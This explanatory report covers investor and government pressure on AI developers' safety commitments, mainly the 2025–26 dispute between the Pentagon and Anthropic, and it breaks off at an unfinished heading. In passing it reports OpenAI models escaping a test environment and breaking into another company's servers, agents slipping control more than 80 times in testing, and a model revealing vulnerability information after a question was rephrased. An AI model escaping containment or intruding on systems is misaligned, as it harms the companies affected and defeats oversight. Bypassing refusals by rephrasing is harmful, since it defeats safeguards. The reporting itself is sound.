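# Investor and government pressure on AI developers' safety commitments

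## What safety commitments do AI developers make, and who can press them to change?

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose models and sell access to them. They also publish limits on their own work, such as which tests a model must pass before release or what customers may do with it. A safety commitment is any such limit that a developer has accepted in public or by contract. Developers wrote most of these limits themselves and can mostly rewrite them, which gives investors and officials a reason to press for changes. Some press for looser limits and others for stricter ones. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) tried to make Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, drop two limits on military use. That November, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for having too few safeguards.

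### Four kinds of commitment

The examples in this table come from Anthropic because a lawsuit and a stock market filing have made many of its internal arrangements public.

| Kind of commitment | Who can change it | How quickly | Who could enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer; both sides, if it is part of a negotiated contract | Weeks | The developer, by cutting off access or relying on the contract | Policy revised in August 2025, in force a month later |
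| Model training and technical safeguards | The developer's engineers | Filters quickly; trained behaviour only with a new model | The developer; buyers can test before they deploy | Real-time filters, with looser settings for approved users |
| Safety framework | Management and the board | Weeks to months | In California, the attorney general, within limits | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 |
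| Corporate structure | Board, shareholders and any controlling trust or nonprofit | Months or years | Shareholders; for a nonprofit, state attorneys general | A trust that elects most of the board |

A usage policy is the set of terms that customers accept. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using Claude to design weapons or to track people without their consent, and it requires a qualified person to review medical or legal advice before it reaches the person it concerns. Anthropic writes this policy alone. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a set of changes on August 15 that took effect on September 15. A customer who breaks the terms risks a warning, restricted service or loss of access. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate, and both parties must sign any change to those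 restrictions.

Enforcement depends on whether the developer can see what the customer is doing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes the policy for Pentagon work as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

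Training and technical safeguards affect the model's behaviour regardless of what the customer has signed. Training shapes what a model tends to do or refuse, while separate filters monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes block it. Filters are fairly easy to adjust, and Anthropic runs programmes that can give approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences looser settings. Trained behaviour is harder to change. According to undisputed evidence before the court, a Claude model does not change once deployed, and altering its behaviour requires training a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies then test before anyone uses it.

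Deleting a clause from a usage policy does not by itself change what the model refuses, so an official who persuades a developer to change its contract wording may still need the developer's engineers to adjust the model. For example, in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for that work.

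A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing and safeguarding more capable models before it trains or releases them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The February version was a complete rewrite, and the later ones made narrower changes.

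California law requires some developers to publish a framework and follow it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set computing threshold. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The state can therefore punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer is largely free to weaken that framework if it publicly explains why. The act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Anthropic handles its duties under the act in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of that policy would not automatically be a breach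 of California law.

Older and broader laws may reach further. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from practices he calls risky. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's servers. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If Bonta wins, developers' public statements about safety will carry more legal weight than most do now.

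Corporate structure determines who makes the final decision on all of the matters above. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how they differ from ordinary corporations. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse. They also have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit, and under Delaware law, which governs both companies, shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance but the public can't.

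Some developers therefore add a controlling body, such as Anthropic's trust or the nonprofit foundation above OpenAI. Changing this structure is slow, and outsiders can influence the outcome. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) described how the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent months reviewing OpenAI's plan to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit. They could complicate or perhaps halt the plan, and during the review they also demanded information about ChatGPT's safety precautions.

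### Who presses, and what they hold

Training these models takes a great deal of outside investment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, with half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Venture capital firms buy minority stakes in young companies. They exert influence mainly through the next round of funding, which they can join, decline to join or attach conditions to. Private equity firms buy large or controlling stakes, usually in established companies, and press for changes in how those companies are run. Their strongest tool is replacing the managers, which is of little use where founders or trustees keep control.

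A strategic investor is a company that also supplies the developer or buys from it, as a cloud provider does. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). The International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which covers Anthropic's plans to go public, noted that strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. But they can exert influence through computing capacity, access to customers and access to officials in Washington. Fortune relayed media reports that Amazon researchers got an Anthropic model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and then took the finding to the White House. An export control followed. Amazon may have acted only out of alarm at the finding, but if the reports are right, an investor helped bring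 about a restriction that it could not have imposed through a shareholder vote.

Sovereign investors, which are funds that invest a state's money, can offer very large sums, and the state may want more than a financial return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentioned a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for an American fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. The US government would then be a part owner of the developers as well as their customer and regulator.

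Once a company lists its shares, public shareholders can also press it to change. At Anthropic they get one vote a share, but the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders' influence comes mainly through the share price. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described a possible case in which OpenAI releases a stronger model first, analysts decide that Anthropic is too slow and too safe, and investors complain on the quarterly call. A falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock, so management might change the safety framework even if nobody asked it to.

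Officials can offer contracts too, but they also hold legal powers that no investor has. Elected officials pass laws, direct federal agencies or, like most state attorneys general, bring lawsuits. Appointed officials run departments that grant security clearances and choose suppliers. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It can also formally designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which excludes that supplier from certain national security procurement. The president can use the Defense Production Act to direct private companies to supply goods needed for national defence.

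Some appointed officials come from business. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, was once a senior executive at Uber. Former executives have the same legal powers as other officeholders, but they also bring experience of commercial deals, contacts and sometimes financial interests from their earlier careers.

### What counts as pressure

Persuasion means giving reasons without threatening a penalty. In ordinary bargaining, each side names its terms, and either can leave if it accepts losing the deal. Pressure begins when one side threatens a penalty beyond losing that deal.

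A hypothetical hospital chain wants a model to send treatment advice to patients without a doctor checking it. The developer's usage policy requires the check, and the developer won't drop it, so the chain buys from a rival. The developer loses only the sale. This is bargaining, and would be even if the buyer were an army and the sale were worth a billion dollars.

Suppose a fund offers a developer $3 billion on the condition that it stops delaying releases for outside testing. This too is bargaining, even if the developer badly needs the money, because the fund is threatening to withhold only the investment they are discussing. It would become pressure if the fund also owned the developer's data centres and hinted that it might switch them off.

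Finally, suppose an official negotiating a $50 million contract tells a developer that unless it accepts the government's terms, no company that supplies the government may buy from it. This is pressure because those customers have no part in the contract. Kahn (2026), in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest*, reported a real threat of this kind, made alongside the threat to cancel Anthropic's contract. Anthropic later told the court that the wider measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

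The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction. The court treated ending a contract, or declining to award one, as an exercise of contractual power, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. It treated barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic as a "secondary boycott" and an exercise of sovereign power. The judge used the distinction to decide which free speech test applied, so the ruling parallels this definition but is not a source for it.

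A weakness of the test is that it measures how far a threat reaches but not how much it hurts. A developer that can't train its next model without the $3 billion may give in to the fund sooner than to the official, so investors could change more commitments by bargaining than officials do by pressure. The test also doesn't settle who is in the right. California's suit against OpenAI is also pressure, since the state is offering no deal and is asking for a court order and money, but the state's declared aim is stronger safeguards.

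### How good the evidence is

Court records are the firmest evidence. The judge in Anthropic's case had the emails between Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as the government's own file on its decision and sworn statements. The government did not dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting at which the Pentagon issued its ultimatum. Together these establish who said what and when. The judge inferred the officials' motives from this material, and another court could read it differently. California's complaint against OpenAI is weaker evidence than a ruling because it is, for now, one party's account. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) and higher than any OpenAI has disclosed publicly.

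Stock market filings are reliable on who holds which votes, because companies are legally liable for misstatements, but they seldom record what an investor said to a chief executive. The public mostly depends on reporters with anonymous sources for accounts of those conversations, and the sources may be well informed but may also have a stake in the story. The account of Amazon's visit to the White House deserves caution for this reason.

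Private agreements are mostly hidden from the public, including investors' side terms, cloud contracts and the tailored terms for government customers. Anthropic's public usage policy bars weapons work and allows for different terms in government contracts, but doesn't specify them. The court order discloses some of these terms. By January 2026, the version of the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The order exists only because of a lawsuit, so evidence is most plentiful where a developer refused and went to court. A developer that quietly agreed may have left no public trace, in which case outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that was never asked.

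## What did the Pentagon demand of Anthropic, and how did the talks fail?

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic accepted most of that but kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides argued over these limits from the fall of 2025 until early March 2026, when the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Neither side disputes the main events, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her ruling of August 27, 2026. They disagree mostly about what people said in a few conversations.

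### Claude's military work before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic reached them through partners that already worked on classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Amazon had spent years building secure cloud systems for the intelligence agencies before it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In 2024 Palantir, a defence contractor that makes data analysis software, partnered with both companies to offer Claude on the systems it runs for military and intelligence agencies.

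From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The limits on military use therefore depended on the contract. The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one and allowed some intelligence collection, but it had always included the two limits.

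The Pentagon raised no security objection to this arrangement at the time. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, gave Claude the highest certification for cloud services that handle unclassified information. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August, Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government, charging civilian agencies $1 each. The court found that the Pentagon had identified no possible supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

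### The "all lawful uses" clause

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept a new clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two limits.

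In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, explained why he wanted the change. He said that when he took over the department's AI work, about six months into the job, he read the existing contracts and found 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on using the model for battlefield management. He compared Claude to an aircraft, arguing that Boeing does not tell the military where it may fly the planes it buys.

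CDR Salamander, a military blogger, found this persuasive. He once served at the headquarters of the international force in Kabul, where part of his job was planning around the restrictions each contributing country had placed on its own troops. He gave the example of a district where only 100 of the 2,500 soldiers could take part in combat missions. A commander there has to check who is allowed to do what before giving an order, and a restricted AI model might cause the same kind of delay.

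A senior administration official made a related argument in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official said that there is considerable grey area around what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk having Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. This seems to be the Pentagon's best argument, because even officials with no plans for either could worry that a supplier would classify an ordinary intelligence project as mass surveillance.

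The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier made the problem more urgent. Claude was among the few models available on classified networks, so Anthropic's terms came close to being the rules for all classified use of such models. Michael said the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others. According to Fortune (2026), he had been shocked by how much the department relied on Anthropic. Bringing in competitors would have eased that dependence even if Anthropic had not changed its contract, but in the meantime the Pentagon could not easily do without Anthropic.

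Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined as those that select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that current models make mistakes that could kill soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

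On surveillance, Anthropic objected mainly to what the law allows. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

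CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer* reports Trump administration officials' reply that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and the Pentagon follows the law. That does not fully address Amodei's concern. Suppose a military office bought a year of phone location records covering a whole city and asked Claude to list everyone who regularly attends a certain mosque. If the purchase and the search were both legal, an "all lawful uses" clause would permit them, while a ban on mass surveillance of Americans might not. The two kinds of contract differ only where the law is permissive or unclear, and those cases worried Anthropic.

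The weapons limit looks easier to negotiate away over time than the surveillance limit, because better models would weaken the reason for it but make the surveillance problem worse.

### The call during a missile attack

On December 4, 2025, negotiators met to discuss the contract. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He treated this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations apart from the usage policy.

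Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael had asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and whether Anthropic would refuse to let its models help stop them because of its ban on autonomous weapons. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered a specific exception for missile defence.

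Other accounts differ in the details. A defence official told the Washington Post that the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile and came up at a meeting in January. In his August podcast interview, Michael described two scenarios. In the first, a swarm of drones attacked a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and AI would pick out the decoys and aim a laser. He recalled Anthropic's side saying they could probably work on that. In the second, there were two minutes left to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile, and he recalled the answer as "call me". Michael said 20 people were in the room and some of the former soldiers among them were furious.

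In the accounts from the Pentagon's side, someone at Anthropic suggested a phone call. Anthropic may have meant to show flexibility by offering exceptions on request, and Michael may have heard a software company asking for a veto over air defence. Both sides could then be describing the same remark fairly honestly. The sworn version slightly supports this reading, since the sentence Lin quoted is about exceptions in general and does not mention a missile.

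The later emails give Anthropic's account some support. Michael wrote to Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. This suggests that Anthropic had offered some kind of exception for defence during the talks, since Michael would otherwise have had little reason to say so. The emails don't establish what anyone said on December 4.

### The emails

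Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. The court described the negotiations as consistently respectful, and the emails are polite, though Michael was blunt about the substance. The government filed the emails as part of its record, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quoted from them after their release at the end of June.

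In January, after weeks without contact, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei restated the two limits. On January 15 he sent a long explanation of the safeguards he wanted, which he said came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He said he was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". In one message he asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses.

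By then Michael had limited room to compromise. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the lawful-use clause included in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against written policy. Amodei had limited room too. Anthropic told the court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

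Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise" in the press. By mid-February an official had told Axios that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic altogether, but would need an orderly replacement first.

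On the evening of Sunday, February 15, Amodei tried to separate the principles from the drafting, writing that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, according to *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes emails from public records. In another email, he objected that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance. A supplier therefore gains nothing from a contract that forbids only surveillance that is already illegal.

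### The question about Venezuela

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Dealings between Anthropic and Palantir after the raid did much to sour the Pentagon talks.

Michael stated under oath that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies operational software. The government's file does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. In his own memorandum, he described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract, and it is undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection.

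Press reports link this episode to the Maduro raid. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid, and a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. Michael told Pirate Wires that the question was the real "trigger point" in the talks. He accused Anthropic of trying to obtain classified information and alleged that it had implied it could halt operations it disliked.

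As the court found, Anthropic had no technical means of disabling Claude in the middle of an operation. It could have tried to end a contract or refused to supply the next version, but neither would have interrupted a raid. Still, Michael may have been sincerely alarmed. His March memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and if he already believed that in January, an innocent question about how the military had used the model could easily have sounded like a threat. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use.

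### The ultimatum

On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials. By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

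At the end, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They do conflict as claims about Anthropic, but they were compatible as bargaining moves because each would make refusal more damaging to the company. An official quoted by Axios said the Pentagon was still talking because "we need them and we need them now".

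Hegseth's remark about other suppliers was only partly true of classified work. Officials told the Washington Post that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified use. Only xAI had also signed for classified systems. The Pentagon was therefore threatening to expel Anthropic before replacements were in place on the classified networks, where it most needed them.

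On the night of February 25, the Pentagon sent what sources described to CBS News as its best and final offer. Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress". A spokesperson said the Pentagon had presented the new wording as a compromise but added legal language that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will". A person familiar with the talks called these additions escape hatches and complained that the deadline left almost no time to review them. As a hypothetical example, a clause might forbid autonomous weapons "except where the Secretary determines otherwise". The contract would then include the limit, but the Secretary could waive it at any time.

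### Refusal and blacklisting

On Thursday, February 26, both sides stated their positions publicly. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and called this a "simple, common-sense request".

The Pentagon rejected a ban on things it had no interest in doing. It seems to have objected mainly to a supplier imposing the rule. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that Pentagon policy still required a human in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, so the department did accept some limits on AI that it had set itself and could change without asking a company. Michael C. Horowitz, who had overseen policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, said that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable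 supplier and that Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology.

Amodei published his refusal that evening. He acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and can choose its suppliers, and he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" do as the Pentagon asked. He offered to keep Claude available, on the terms Anthropic had proposed, for as long as the Pentagon needed to move to another supplier.

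Michael responded by calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. In his August interview, Michael remembered the refusal as an outburst against Trump, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei's statement that Thursday mentions none of them. Michael may have been thinking of an internal memo by Amodei that leaked the following week.

More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the developers by making each afraid that the others would give in. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Washington Post that the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract, and that going further would be a serious escalation.

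At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to force the military to obey its terms of service. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to do so.

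A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting a veto over the military's operational decisions. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped an airline that sold seats to the army from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

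Several civilian agencies acted quickly, though none had been part of the argument over autonomous weapons. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending its use of Claude. The agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile told teams to pause work that relied on Anthropic's models.

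### "We are very close here"

The negotiations continued anyway. On March 2 Michael completed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached revised wording, which he said he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". That day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter announcing the designation.

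The court found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum. Lin inferred that the government was negotiating with Anthropic privately while punishing it publicly. A less damaging reading is that Michael still hoped a signed contract would resolve the problem, but the formal process moved faster than the negotiations. Either way, by March 4 he thought the two drafts were close.

It is not clear why the last attempt failed, but the leak of an internal memo by Amodei may have made a deal harder to reach. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on March 4. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, and Amodei's memo called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" and accused both parties to it of lying. The government later cited the memo in court. The leak cannot explain the blacklisting, because the formal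 designation does not mention the memo and nothing suggests that officials had seen it by March 3.

On March 5 the Pentagon announced the designation. It said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He described recent talks as productive but said Anthropic would go to court. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the two men were negotiating again (Business Standard, *Anthropic reopens talks with US Pentagon after feud over AI safety*). Anthropic sued on March 9.

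### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's post, and the Pentagon kept using Claude during the war. On March 17 the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in Iran operations. He also said the department was pursuing several alternative models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

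The deadline for finishing moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. An early March memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days, which moved the deadline to the start of September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated April 2, that set another 180-day period, which ended on September 29 if counted from the memo's date.

A settlement looked possible for a while in the spring. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and several agencies arranged to use it. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials. Soon afterwards Trump told CNBC that a deal to use Anthropic's models at the Pentagon was possible, according to *Τραμπ*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Trump also said that OpenAI had already taken over Anthropic's former role.

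No deal with the Pentagon followed. Curi (2026) reported in early September, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, that Michael still supported the blacklisting and that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic. A week later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October. Lin's ruling had left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington also upheld a second designation, made under a different law.

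After the appeals ruling, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 relayed the details in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run platform that analysts use to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other models processed the results and helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders.

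Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a system once other software depends on it. That supports Michael's worry about relying on a single supplier. The delay also weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was an urgent danger, since the Pentagon kept Claude in wartime intelligence work for more than six months after announcing this. Officials may have judged that withdrawing Claude suddenly would be more dangerous than keeping it.

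On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. His reasons, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), were that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's supply chain is full of companies that develop weapons. Asked whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or the things that Anthropic refuses to do. This answer is narrower than the spokesperson's statement and leaves open some use elsewhere in the department.

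His description of the terms is also broader than the two limits. It resembles the 25 pages he remembered finding in the old contracts. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of those terms during the talks. Because the two sides never signed a new agreement, he could fairly say that Anthropic's earlier terms had been that strict, but they were not the terms it was defending when the talks collapsed.

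By then Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. On November 18, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither side had announced a settlement.

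## Who were the officials, and did their business past matter?

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a former Uber executive. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, founded the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI during the talks, is a venture capitalist. *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* (Nguyen, 2026), published the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, grouped Michael and Feinberg together. Critics suspect that officials like these brought business methods, or their own financial interests, into the government's decisions.

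The officials may have acted out of financial interest. Evidence for this would be that an official held a stake in a rival developer at the time of a decision, that he did not recuse himself, and that the terms favoured the rival. Another possibility is that a former dealmaker kept his old habits, in which case he would probably have treated Anthropic differently than a career official would. Or the officials may have been doing their jobs, which would be supported by a written policy that applied to every supplier or a rationale that people with no business ties also accept. More than one of these explanations can be true, since an official can profit from a policy he would have pursued anyway.

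### Stephen Feinberg

Feinberg holds the most senior office of the three men but has the weakest documented connection to the dispute. According to the Department of Defense's *Stephen A. Feinberg*, he became deputy secretary in March 2025 and manages the department's daily operations as its chief operating officer. That position would let him intervene in most large contracts. Press reports place him at the February 24 meeting, but the undisputed account of it concerns what Hegseth said. No email, order or memorandum made public so far ties Feinberg to the demand or to the blacklisting, though he may have done more in private.

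The evidence of possible conflicts of interest is stronger elsewhere in Feinberg's work. ProPublica found that Cerberus owned or held a majority of at least four companies with awards under Golden Dome, a planned missile shield whose head reports directly to Feinberg. More than 2,000 companies received such awards. Feinberg listed assets of at least $2 billion when Trump nominated him, and he agreed to give up his stake in Cerberus, possibly by moving assets into trusts for his adult children. He also arranged to keep buying accounting, tax and health care services from the firm until April 2026, and Pentagon officials later let that arrangement continue with no end date. Cerberus says he has fully divested and that the services have nothing to do with its investments. The Pentagon says he has no direct responsibility for Golden Dome purchases and has complied with the law.

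Senator Elizabeth Warren has pursued the matter in several letters. In her July *Follow Up Letter from Senator Warren to Stephen Feinberg on Golden Dome* (2026), she asked what part Feinberg plays in choosing contractors and whether he has discussed bids from Cerberus companies. The American Prospect's *Top Defense Official Could Reap Windfall From DOD Settlement* (2026) raised a separate problem, a $40 billion lawsuit against the Pentagon by Ligado Networks, a satellite company that Cerberus backs. It also quoted Warren's complaint that Feinberg had hired several important staff with ties to his old firm.

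An official index of divestiture certificates from the Office of Government Ethics has no entry for him, but this doesn't show that he kept his stake. The certificates let officials defer capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest, and giving assets to a trust is not a sale.

Ms. Magazine's *The Cerberus Men* (2026) argues that private equity is reshaping the Pentagon. The hiring and the Golden Dome awards give that argument some support, but they offer little evidence about Anthropic's exclusion. None of the Cerberus companies in these stories makes general-purpose AI models, so it is hard to see how Cerberus would have gained from it.

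### Emil Michael's holdings

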